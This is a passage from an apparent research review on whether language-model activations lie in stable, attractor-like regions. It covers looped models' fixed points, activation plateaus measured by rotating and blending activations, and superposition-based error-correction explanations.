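Researchers have also tried to turn recurrent networks into finite automata, machines with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. An automaton that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". In 1992, Lee Giles and colleagues extracted automata from networks that had learned small artificial languages. They divided the state space into cells by cutting the range of each hidden unit into intervals,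 treated every occupied cell as a state, recorded which cell followed which, and merged the cells that behaved alike. Clustering the hidden states is another way to divide the space.

This method always produces discrete states, whether or not the network has any. Cutting a ring into eight arcs gives an eight-state automaton, but the network's dynamics are no different at the cuts. A better test is whether the automaton still matches the network on strings much longer than those used to build it. If the clusters correspond to basins, small errors die out at every step and the automaton should keep matching. On a continuous attractor, errors within a cluster accumulate until the automaton and the network disagree.

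### One pass through a transformer has no attractors

A standard transformer applies a different step at each layer. Each of Qwen2-0.5B's 24 layers has its own weights, so a state that layer 5 would leave unchanged may move a long way in layer 6. There is therefore no single rule for a state to be a fixed point of, and the computation stops after 24 layers whether or not the state has stopped changing.

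The early layers can still send many different activations to nearly the same place, as a Hopfield network does, which is why people talk about attractors in transformers. This resemblance supports the claim that some differences between states shrink on the way to the output, which is what a stable region requires. The word "attractor" also implies stronger claims that the resemblance doesn't support, such as that the state would stay where it is if the computation continued. Basins over whole texts are a separate possibility, because generating text reuses the same weights for every word. But the cache grows with each word, so the system never returns to exactly the same state.

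Attractors and basins have their literal meaning in looped language models, also called recurrent-depth models, which run a block of layers several times before choosing each word. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) writes the computation as h(t+1) = Φ(h(t)), where h is the internal state and Φ is the looped block. Two passes through a block, as in GLM-5.4, are too few to tell whether the state would settle, so the evidence comes from smaller models that researchers can run for many loops.

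### What looped language models do

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights. Huginn starts from a random state and receives the prompt again in every loop. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 0 per cent with one loop to about 35 per cent with 32.

Huginn's developers ran the model for 128 loops and measured how far each token's earlier states were from its final state, to see where the states were heading. Many tokens' states converged to a fixed point, more slowly for the key words of a question. Others orbited, such as the state for the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette. A few, called "sliders", kept drifting in one direction.

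Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that orbits and sliders are rare. On the same kind of problem, about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point, or 0.14 per cent after a long prompt describing a persona. These figures depend on thresholds they set by eye, but such failures were rare under every setting they tried. In a model with several layers in its loop, each layer has its own fixed point. The state follows the same closed path in every loop, so it looks stationary only when measured at the same layer each time.

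They compared four looped models. Huginn, a looped version of Llama and a model called Parcae settled quickly, but Ouro, with 1.4 billion weights, continued to drift. One likely reason is that Ouro does not receive the prompt again in each loop. Blayney and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified update,

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e,

where e is the prompt's embedding and A and B are matrices. The difference between two starting states then shrinks only if the spectral radius of A, its long-run growth factor per loop, is below 1. In three looped versions of ordinary models it was between 0.45 and 0.52. A factor of 0.5 reduces a difference to 1/256 of its size in eight loops. When they trained small models with the factor fixed at 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the number of loops used in training.

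These fixed points do not divide the state space as Hopfield's do. Huginn's developers restarted it from several random states and found the same behaviour each time, which they call path independence. The simplified update is also path independent when the factor is below 1. For a given prompt, every starting state leads to the same fixed point, so the whole space is a single basin. Two prompts give different results because each prompt changes e, which moves the fixed point. So even in a network with literal attractors, different answers need not correspond to different basins. Convergence alone does not show whether the fixed points for many prompts form clusters or spread out evenly.

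Convergence also takes time, and some tokens take longer than others. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a small looped model with 57 million weights and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed from one loop to the next. Half of the tokens had settled by about loop 6. A third were still changing at loop 7, a tenth at loop 8 and one in a thousand at loop 16. Spaces settled soonest and content words last. A rule that stopped each token when its predictions stopped changing matched the quality of eight loops with an average of 4.94. A linear probe trained to predict from a single state whether a token had finished needed nearly all eight. Comparing two successive outputs was therefore more informative than examining a single state, at least with a linear probe and in a model of this size trained only once.

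Whether looped models settle depends heavily on their design. *Solve the Loop* (2026) presents Attractor Models, which repeat a block until the state has almost stopped moving and only then choose a word. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports disagreement over whether looped models should learn fixed points, since some developers prefer a small, fixed number of loops. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) examines an unmodified looped model that answers questions about images, and shows that most tokens kept moving in the late loops instead of stabilising. This evidence is a visualisation rather than a count, but it shows that repeating a block does not guarantee an attractor.

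### Wrong answers as attractors

Small looped networks that solve puzzles come closer to Hopfield's picture, because they can settle on wrong answers. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which solves 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. In some of its failures, the state converged to a fixed point that represented an incorrect grid. The grids at these false attractors break some Sudoku rules, but fewer than similar grids do. On the harder puzzles it solved, the state lingered near one point for many loops and then jumped to the solution.

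A correct answer was not always a fixed point either. On puzzles with a single row or cell missing, the model stayed at the correct solution only about 75 per cent of the time. Ren and Liu attribute this to its training, which had included only very hard puzzles. Adding easier versions fixed this and raised accuracy on the hard set to 59.9 per cent. Also making repeated attempts, with altered inputs and several trained versions of the model, raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent. That fits the idea of basins, since a new attempt can avoid the basin where an earlier one got stuck.

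Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, tracked how such traps changed during training. They trained a small looped transformer to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, which gives 6,561 candidate solutions. Early in training, when the network could not yet solve the problems, its state space divided into basins around many fixed points, most of them wrong answers. At about 150,000 steps, the wrong answers lost their stability and became saddle points. States now came close to them but then escaped, and began to converge on the correct solution.

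The saddle points still matter because they delay convergence. Lai and colleagues took four kinds of looped model, each with its own task, and varied the starting state while keeping the problem the same. They coloured each starting state by the number of loops it needed to converge. The resulting map was smooth for easy problems but fractal for hard ones, with finer structure at every magnification. On the hard problems, a tiny change in the starting state could multiply the number of loops many times over. The states that got stuck decoded to almost correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit. Some of Ren and Liu's false attractors may be saddles of this kind, since a state that takes thousands of loops to escape looks trapped if the run stops sooner.

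Lai and colleagues call these areas basins, but they group starting states by how long the model takes to reach the solution, not by where it ends. If every starting state leads to the solution, an observer can predict the final answer without knowing the starting state. Predicting how long the model will take is much harder, because near a fractal boundary a small rounding error in the recorded starting state can put it on the wrong side. If the program stops after a fixed number of loops, that error can change the predicted output from a solved grid to one with a repeated digit.

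## Do the activations of language models lie in stable regions?

Although an ordinary transformer has no attractors, its layers may shrink some differences between states and stretch others. Since 2024, researchers have tested for this in more than a dozen models by changing an activation and measuring how far the output moves. The output barely changes while the activation stays close to one that real text produces, then changes quickly as it moves further away. There is weaker evidence that the areas where the output barely changes are discrete regions, or that each one corresponds to a meaning.

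### Disturbing one activation

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel studied GPT-2 small, whose states have 768 dimensions. They gave it ten-token pieces of web text and took the last token's activation after the first layer. They then rotated this vector towards a random direction without changing its length and ran the remaining layers. They measured the effect with the KL divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities, which is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they diverge.

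The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a large disturbance that moves the point by about 68 per cent of its distance from zero. Heimersheim and Mendel saw no such plateau when they started from a vector of random numbers instead of a real activation.

States within 40 degrees of each other may still lead to different outputs. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction that the network uses. Real activations also share a large common component (Rumbelow, 2026, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*), so any two of them point in similar directions. Another real activation with quite different predictions may therefore lie well inside the 40 degrees. Heimersheim and Mendel found that the output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real one than in a random direction.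 Heimersheim later became less confident in that result, because the choice of random directions may explain much of the difference.

The comparison with random numbers also has a weakness. As Heimersheim himself noted, it may only show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution", meaning outside the states it normally produces. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested more realistic substitutes, built from the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split each activation into a few meaningful parts. These artificial activations resembled real ones in a test of sensitivity to different directions, but they had no plateaus like those around real ones. Combining plausible parts is therefore not enough to produce such plateaus.

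### Blending two prompts

A plateau around one activation doesn't show what lies beyond its edge. Janiak and colleagues therefore moved from one real activation to another. Their experiment has four steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in".
2. Run the model on each and record the activation after the first layer at the last position. Call the two activations A and B.
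3. Blend them as A + α(B − A), for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0.3, the blend is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B.
4. Run the first prompt again with each blend in place of A, and measure how far the last layer's output moves from its original value.

If F(X) is the last layer's output when the activation is X and the rest of the first prompt stays fixed, this distance is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

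where the double bars stand for ordinary distance. Janiak and colleagues divide it by d(1), so that every graph runs from 0 to 1. If the output moved evenly in one direction, the graph would be a straight line with a slope of 1.

They tried three pairs with dissimilar last words in Qwen2-0.5B, including "realized he was" and "realized he had". Each graph started flat, jumped steeply, and flattened again. The model's top prediction was "quiet" after "was very" and "a" after "was in". The difference between the logits of "quiet" and "a" followed a similar curve, so the jump reflects a change in what the model predicts.

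The first flat stretch is direct evidence of a plateau, because the output stays near its original value. The second is less direct, because the output could keep moving while its distance from the original value, d(α), stays constant. Ruling this out requires also measuring the distance between successive outputs, which Janiak and colleagues did not do.

### Does a straight line mean a shared region?

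Three pairs of similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues conclude that both activations in such a pair probably lie in the same stable region.

A straight line is weak evidence that A and B share a stable region, because an untrained network, which has no stable regions, also produces one. Any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance, so the line may show only that A and B are close together. If they share a stable region, the output should barely move between them, so d(1) should be small. Dividing by d(1) hides its size, because the graph then looks the same whether the output moved a little or a lot.

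Janiak and colleagues also sorted prompt pairs by the steepest slope of their graphs. Pairs with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a maximum above 10 ended in different ones. They take this as further evidence that stable regions correspond to meanings. But in one of the low-slope pairs, one passage ends in "struck up 'Jockey to the" and the other in "The sale of big furniture barely paid the". These have little in common except "the". After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably depends mainly on the last word, so the regions in this experiment may represent little more than which word came last.

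The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions, even for very similar prompts. If so, "mist" and "dust" may share a region in a small model but lie in separate regions in a large one. This is plausible, but it makes the link between similarity and regions harder to test, because either a straight line or a jump would fit the explanation for a similar pair.

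### The effect of training and size

In a larger test, Janiak and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books through three Qwen2 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion weights, and two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion. OLMo's developers published versions from different stages of training, so the researchers could use the same test to track the plateaus as they formed.

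Before training, when the weights were still random, the median curve was close to a straight line, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce these plateaus. The curve became steeper during training, but the steepening levelled off earlier in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. The curves were also steeper in larger models of both families. Janiak and colleagues call the experiments preliminary in a workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute* (2024), and the trend with size rests on only five models.

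In the earlier pairs, such as "was very" and "was in", both endings follow the same words, so at α = 1 the model is in exactly the state that the second prompt would produce. With unrelated prompts, the model at α = 1 combines the last activation of one passage with the earlier words of another, which no text would produce. The jump is then between a real state and a hybrid, and some of its steepness could come from this mismatch. The untrained networks had the same mismatch but showed no jump, so training must matter whether or not the mismatch contributes.

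A steeper median curve could mean that the model has developed more regions, or that the boundaries between existing regions have become sharper. To find out which, Janiak and colleagues examined flat slices of the state space, each passing through three real activations, A, B and C. They ran OLMo-7B on points all over each slice and coloured each point by how closely its output matched the outputs for A (red), B (green) and C (blue). Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training progressed, patches of solid colour appeared and their borders sharpened. In a few slices, one patch seems to have split into two between stages, so both explanations may be partly right.

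These pictures are the most vivid evidence for discrete regions, but each shows only two of the 4,096 dimensions in OLMo-7B's state. Two separate patches in a slice could belong to one region that connects outside the slice, just as a flat cut through a horseshoe can show two separate patches of metal.

The evidence that stable regions are much larger than polytopes also has a gap. Janiak and colleagues counted the last-layer gates in Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differed between the two ends of a blend. This count underestimates the number of polytope boundaries crossed, because it leaves out the other layers and any gate that switched and then switched back. But it doesn't show where along the path the gates switched. If most of them switched during the jump, most of the counted boundaries lie at the edge of a region, and the count is weak evidence of how many polytopes lie inside it.

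### How plateaus form inside the network

Matthew Shinkle and Stefan Heimersheim investigated where plateaus come from in October 2025, using GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They blended two activations by rotating from one direction to the other, because a straight blend passes closer to zero than either end does. They also measured the output's distance from both ends at once. If x is the output for a blend, and a and b are the outputs for the two prompts, their measure is

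‖x − a‖ / (‖x − a‖ + ‖x − b‖),

which is 0 at the first prompt's output and 1 at the second's.

They recorded this measure after every layer and found that each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Blending later in the network left fewer layers to do this, and the plateaus were less pronounced. When they kept the number of layers between blending and measuring the same, early layers had a stronger effect than late ones, but late layers still contributed. Janiak and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in Qwen2-1.5B, where blending after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave smoother curves that still jumped near the middle.

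A simple calculation shows how small effects can build up in this way. Suppose a state lies a fraction t of the way along the path from A to B, and every layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³. This rule leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and moves every other value slightly towards the nearer end. A state 40 per cent of the way along moves to 35 per cent after one layer, 20 per cent after three, and 3 per cent after five. A state that starts at 60 per cent reaches 97 per cent after five layers. No single layer separates the two states sharply, but after five layers these fairly similar blends are near opposite ends. Real layers differ from one another and don't follow such a simple rule.

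Shinkle and Heimersheim then asked which part of a layer is responsible. Attention was a plausible candidate because its softmax function can itself produce plateaus. An attention weight is close to zero when its score is far below the others and close to one when its score is far above them, and in either case small changes to the score barely change the weight.

They tested this by freezing one kind of block at a time. For every blend, they replaced the attention blocks' outputs with the average over all blends, so that these outputs no longer varied between blends. The plateaus largely survived. When they did the same to the feedforward blocks, the plateaus vanished. Freezing the feedforward blocks removes most of the network's nonlinearity, which should flatten the jump somewhat. The attention result is more informative because it shows that feedforward blocks can produce plateaus almost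 on their own.

LayerNorm, GPT-2's normalisation step, was another possible cause. Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed LayerNorm, and the curves were almost identical. That model was first trained with LayerNorm and then adapted to its removal, so its other parts may have learned to do what LayerNorm did. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start would be a cleaner test.

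They also measured the distance between the outputs for successive blends, which deals with the flagpole problem. These distances were small on both plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary. The feedforward blocks were also most sensitive to their inputs at the boundary. This peak in sensitivity narrowed from layer to layer, partly because most of the blends had already moved away from the boundary by the later layers.

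Feedforward units also switched on and off more often per unit of distance at the boundary than on the plateaus. This supports the suspicion that many of the gates counted in Qwen2-0.5B switched during the jump. But the increase was only moderate, so the plateaus probably contain many polytope boundaries too.

Most of this evidence comes from example pairs in a single model, and Shinkle and Heimersheim show other pairs whose curves stay fairly straight. If plateaus sharpen with every layer, depth may also explain some of the effect of model size, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. Depth can't explain a difference between the two larger Qwen2 models, though, because both have 28 layers.

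### Newer models and the Gemma exception

Janiak and colleagues mention that they saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, with the "notable exception" of Gemma, a family of open models from Google, but they don't explain why Gemma differs. An exception in such a widely used family would be important because it would mean that a model can perform well without stable regions.

Later work makes the exception look less serious. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated layer 2 activations from 30 short pieces of web text, and small rotations had almost no effect on the second-to-last layer. Their main results also held in five other models, with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The results did not depend on whether they measured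 the effect on the output probabilities or on a late layer's activations.

The two findings about Gemma don't necessarily conflict. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved away from one activation in a chosen direction, whereas Janiak and colleagues blended two activations. A model could have a flat area around each real activation and a gradual slope between them. Someone would have to repeat the blending experiment on the same version of Gemma to settle the matter.

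Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also show why a single width for a plateau is misleading. They first tried to define the plateau's edge by the same amount of output change in every direction, but some directions never reached that threshold and others crossed it after a very small rotation. This happened because, by one measure, the most responsive directions had up to 70 times as much effect as the least responsive. They then set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the largest effect that both could reach. This makes the edges comparable but, like dividing by d(1), removes the absolute size of the effect. Even a straight line reaches half its height somewhere, so the evidence for a plateau is the curve's flat start, not the existence of an edge.

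In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) also found boundaries in the newer models Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, with highly sensitive barriers between natural activations but generally not between artificial ones.

### Blends that lead to a third answer

Other experiments make language models look much smoother. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 whether apples are red, but replaced the vector for "apples" with a blend of the vectors for "apples" and "bananas". As the share of "bananas" grew, the probability of "yes" fell smoothly and that of "no" rose. When they asked whether the blend was a fruit, the model always answered "yes".

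They also asked for the fruit's most common colour. Llama 3's output was "red" at one end of the blend and "yellow" at the other, but "green" in the middle. The same happened with Gemma 1 and Mistral, and partly with Gemma 2. Marro and colleagues infer that these models treat points between two words as meaningful concepts of their own.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the stable-region picture, in which every blend behaves like one of its two ends. It is weaker evidence against a version with many regions, because a straight path between two regions can pass through a third. Apples and bananas are also similar words, and Janiak and colleagues found gradual changes for similar words.

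The methods also differ. Marro and colleagues changed the input vector for a word in the middle of the question, so the blend affected the answer through attention from later positions. They plotted the probabilities of particular answers and did not measure how steeply the output changed. A curve can look smooth in such a plot even if most of its rise happens in a small part of the range. Running both measurements on the same blends would show whether the two groups' results actually conflict.

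A deeper limitation of both kinds of experiment is that almost all the blends are artificial. The activations at the two ends come from text, but there is no evidence that any text would produce the points between them. A sharp jump halfway may lie in a part of the state space that the model never reaches in use, in which case it would show how the network handles invalid states rather than how it separates real ones.

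### How many regions are there?

Nobody has counted the stable regions in a language model. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about size is indirect and say that estimating the regions' size or number would strengthen it.

Regions are easy to count if the space is divided in some other way. Rumbelow takes a model's activations one at a time and groups them by direction. An activation joins a region if it is close enough to the activation stored for that region, and otherwise it starts a new one. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B-it, a small chat model, this gave 226 regions with the loosest of five thresholds and 18,674 with the strictest. Rumbelow shows that such regions are useful for detecting concepts, but they are not stable regions, because the method does not check whether the output changes at their borders. The exact borders also depend on the order in which the activations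 are processed.

A count based on the output would need a threshold too, and it would apply to only one layer and one context at a time. Comparing random pairs of prompts is also an inefficient way to count regions. If a model had K equally common regions, two random prompts would fall in the same one with probability 1/K. A sample of 1,000 pairs would therefore most likely contain no matches whether the model had ten thousand regions or a million.

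## Why would training make a network resist small disturbances?

Untrained transformers have no activation plateaus, so training must produce them. But language models are trained only to predict text, and that training doesn't include the changes experimenters make to activations, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to resist them. One proposed explanation is that the way networks store information creates small errors everywhere, which the layers must remove to compute reliably.

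### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether the text is in French. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a state of 896 numbers could hold only 896 features. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks learn to do this.

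One of the arrangements they found fits three features into a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

To read a feature, a network multiplies each number in the state by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the products. If only feature 1 is present, the state is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings, called interference, arise because the directions overlap. A ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves the correct answer of 1, 0 and 0.

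The readings are less accurate when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 2 are present, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and the readings after a ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. If all three are present, their directions add up to (0, 0), which is also the state when none is present, so no reading method can tell these two cases apart.

Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7 per cent of cases. Elhage and colleagues varied how often features were active in a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored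 four, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. An active feature in the pentagon produces a false reading of about +0.31 for each of its neighbours, which a ReLU removes only if the network subtracts a threshold first.

A high-dimensional space has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. In 896 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. But if 50 features are present at once, their overlaps with another feature's direction add up to a typical error of about 0.24.

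### Computing with features that overlap

A network also has to combine features, for example to detect a question in French from the features "French" and "question". If each feature is either 0 or 1, one unit can do this by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both features are present. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, too many for each to have its own unit.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that far fewer units are enough if only a few features are present at a time. Each unit connects to a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are present. To check whether both features in a particular pair are present, the network averages all the units connected to both. Other pairs also activate some of these units, but averaging keeps the error small.

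Small errors can grow quickly over several steps, however. If both inputs to the formula above are 0.98 instead of 1, the output is 0.96. If the next steps combine values with the same error, the results are 0.92, 0.84, 0.68 and 0.36, so after five steps the answer is closer to "no" than to "yes". Hänni and colleagues solve this by inserting a layer that removes errors after each computing layer. Its main component is a rounding function, which in its simplest form uses two ReLUs:

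round(x) = 3 × ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 × ReLU(x − 2/3).

A function that returns 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3, with a steep ramp in between, can remove small errors between steps of a computation. For example, it turns 0.96 into exactly 1. Small changes near 0 or 1 have no effect on the result, while changes near ½ triple in size. If a language model's layers do something similar, slightly disturbing an activation will have almost no effect.

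Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights computes the pairs. But their error-removing layer has to match the directions in which the network stores its features, and random weights would not match them. This fits the absence of plateaus before training. The proofs show only that such networks can exist, and they assume that features are all-or-nothing and rarely present. Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as weak evidence for error correction and accept that their whole approach could be "thoroughly confused".

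### Testing whether feature directions are special

Plateaus alone can't show that a network is removing interference. An error-correcting network should also respond more to a change in one feature than to an equally large change that mixes several, since the mixture looks more like noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction and developed a test for it.

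For each direction, they recorded the plateau-breaking angle, the rotation at which the effect crossed their threshold. They repeated this with mixtures of two directions in different proportions. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so they used candidate features. To make a "contrastive" direction, they took at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and averaged the differences between their activations. Their 33 contrastive directions covered ten natural languages, nine programming languages and 14 concepts such as gender and wealth. They tested the 318 pairs of directions that overlapped least.

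The results for a pair closely fit the formula

(x / a)^p + (y / b)^p = 1.

Here a and b are the sizes of the smallest pushes that break the plateau along each direction alone, and x and y are the amounts of each direction in a mixed push that just breaks it. For a rotation, the size of the push is the sine of the angle. The exponent p, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit to the data, describes how mixed pushes compare with pushes along a single direction.

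Suppose a = b = 1, and a push of size 1 is split evenly between two directions at right angles, which puts 0.71 in each. If p = 2, the formula gives 0.71² + 0.71² = 1, so the mixed push breaks the plateau at the same size as a push in one direction. If p = 3, the sum is 0.71, and the mixed push has to be 12 per cent larger to break the plateau. If p is extremely large, each direction has its own threshold, and the mixed push has to be 41 per cent larger.

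With p = 2, only the length of the push matters, not its direction, by Pythagoras's theorem. This is still true for the three overlapping directions in the plane. A push of size 1 along f₁ has components of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 along the three directions, and their squares add up to 1.5. A push at right angles to f₁ has components of 0, 0.87 and −0.87, whose squares also add up to 1.5. The network would respond equally to both pushes, although only the first is along a feature.

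A network with p = 2 could be more sensitive to some directions than to others, which would turn the circle of plateau-breaking pushes into an ellipse. But an ellipse has only one axis per dimension, so it can't single out more features than the space has dimensions. Mixtures of the most effective features would also have more effect than the least effective feature alone. An exponent above 2 avoids both limits by making each pure direction more effective than comparable mixtures.

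| Directions | How they were chosen | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The most active parts found by a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Optimised | Search for the largest effect on a later layer | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random difference | Average difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
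| Principal component | Directions in which real activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | Drawn at random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

These figures are for Gemma-2-9B. The contrastive result also held in the five other models, and with a different layer, threshold or source of text. The result for optimised directions is weaker, because its interval overlaps the intervals of all three controls.

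The random-difference control is the most informative because it shows that a direction made from real activations doesn't automatically have a high p. It uses the same method as the contrastive directions, but with unrelated texts. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

The effect is real but small. With p = 2.42, an even mixture has to be only about 6 per cent larger than a pure push. One possible reason is that the candidate directions only roughly match the model's true features. This was tested on a small artificial network that removes noise from its inputs and has 4, 8 or 16 times as many features as hidden units. Along its known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest when the features were most crowded. Moderately misaligned directions gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to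 the values in language models. This shows that error correction can produce the pattern, but because the network was designed to correct errors, the result doesn't rule out other causes.

A high p alone does not identify a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They describe this as a tentative conclusion from preliminary experiments.

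Another result counts somewhat against the theory. If sparse autoencoders find a model's true features, activations built from those features should have plateaus, but the synthetic activations tested in GPT-2 did not. Either the autoencoder's features aren't the ones GPT-2 corrects, or the combinations were still unrealistic. The second explanation is plausible, since *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* showed that the features' relative strengths and the overlap between them affect how realistic an activation is.

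### Other reasons for robustness

Networks could also learn a general resistance to disturbance, unrelated to superposition. They do compensate for some kinds of damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that when researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the network make up for some of the loss, but unreliably. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), models recovered from corrupted inputs gradually, layer by layer. Removing all eight attention heads from any one layer of a small model barely reduced its accuracy on average. General robustness could explain plateaus, but it doesn't explain why pure contrastive directions have more effect than mixtures.

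Another possibility is that natural activations lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the state space, and the network moves nearby states back towards it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that this broadly fits their observations. It might also explain a p above 2, if the surface extends along each of two directions but not between them. For example, there is plenty of Arabic text and Haskell code, but very little text halfway between the two.

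Plateaus could also result from learning to tell categories apart. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a network stretches or shrinks a small patch of its input space on the way to a hidden layer. In networks trained to recognise images, stretching was strongest near the boundaries between categories and weakest near the training examples. When they blended a picture of a 7 into a picture of a 6, stretching increased during training in the middle of the path but stayed low at the ends. In a larger network that classified photographs, the contrast increased with depth, as it does for plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

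Some stretching near a boundary is unavoidable in a classifier's final output, because the answer has to change somewhere. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured stretching in hidden layers, which is more informative. Choosing the next word is also a form of classification, so training could produce plateaus in language models too, but the study tested only small artificial tasks and images. Most of its evidence comes from blended images, though ambiguous digits made by another network also showed more stretching than clear ones.

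### Why training leaves room for error

A classifier can benefit from being right by a wide margin. In the four-unit Hopfield network described earlier, each unit's total has a size of 3 at the stored pattern, and each wrong neighbour changes it by 2, so the unit still gets the right answer with one wrong neighbour but not with two. With a larger total, it would still be right with more wrong neighbours.

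*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training increases such margins. Training keeps raising the probability of the correct answer even after that answer is the most likely. In a simplified network of units with values of 1 and −1, an example with margin M changes the weights in proportion to 1 − tanh(M). This factor is 1 at a margin of 0, 0.24 at a margin of 1 and 0.005 at a margin of 3. Training therefore concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins, and this creates basins around the training data.

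Pham and colleagues then tested diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly revising a whole sequence of random tokens. Models trained on little data restored corrupted training texts but changed unseen ones. With more data, the basins around training texts shrank and those around unseen texts grew, until the model recovered both equally well. This suggests that resistance to disturbance is not just a side effect of memorisation, at least in these models. Ordinary language models also learn by raising the probability of correct tokens, but the link to plateaus is indirect because Pham and colleagues corrupted tokens rather than activations.

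Wide margins can't fully explain this resistance to small disturbances either. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) shows that in image classifiers of several designs, natural inputs lie close to a boundary within large subspaces. A network can therefore tolerate a large disturbance in most random directions and still be fragile in many others.

### Layers that undo each other's work

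Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a process inside language models that could remove disturbances. They compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. It would be −1 if the contributions pointed in exactly opposite directions, and zero or above if layers simply built on one another. Like plateaus, this pattern was absent early in training and appeared later.

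Scaling up the earlier layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and scaling it down weakened the opposition, as expected if the next layer was responding to the earlier one. In a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the calculated response to small changes showed some opposition in about 3,000 of the 4,096 directions. Among the strongest directions in the previous layer's contribution, many had a response close to −1, which reduced a change of 1 to nearly 0. Others had a response of about 0.5, which increased a change of 1 to about 1.5. The layer therefore removes some changes and amplifies others, which is the kind of selectivity that error correction needs.

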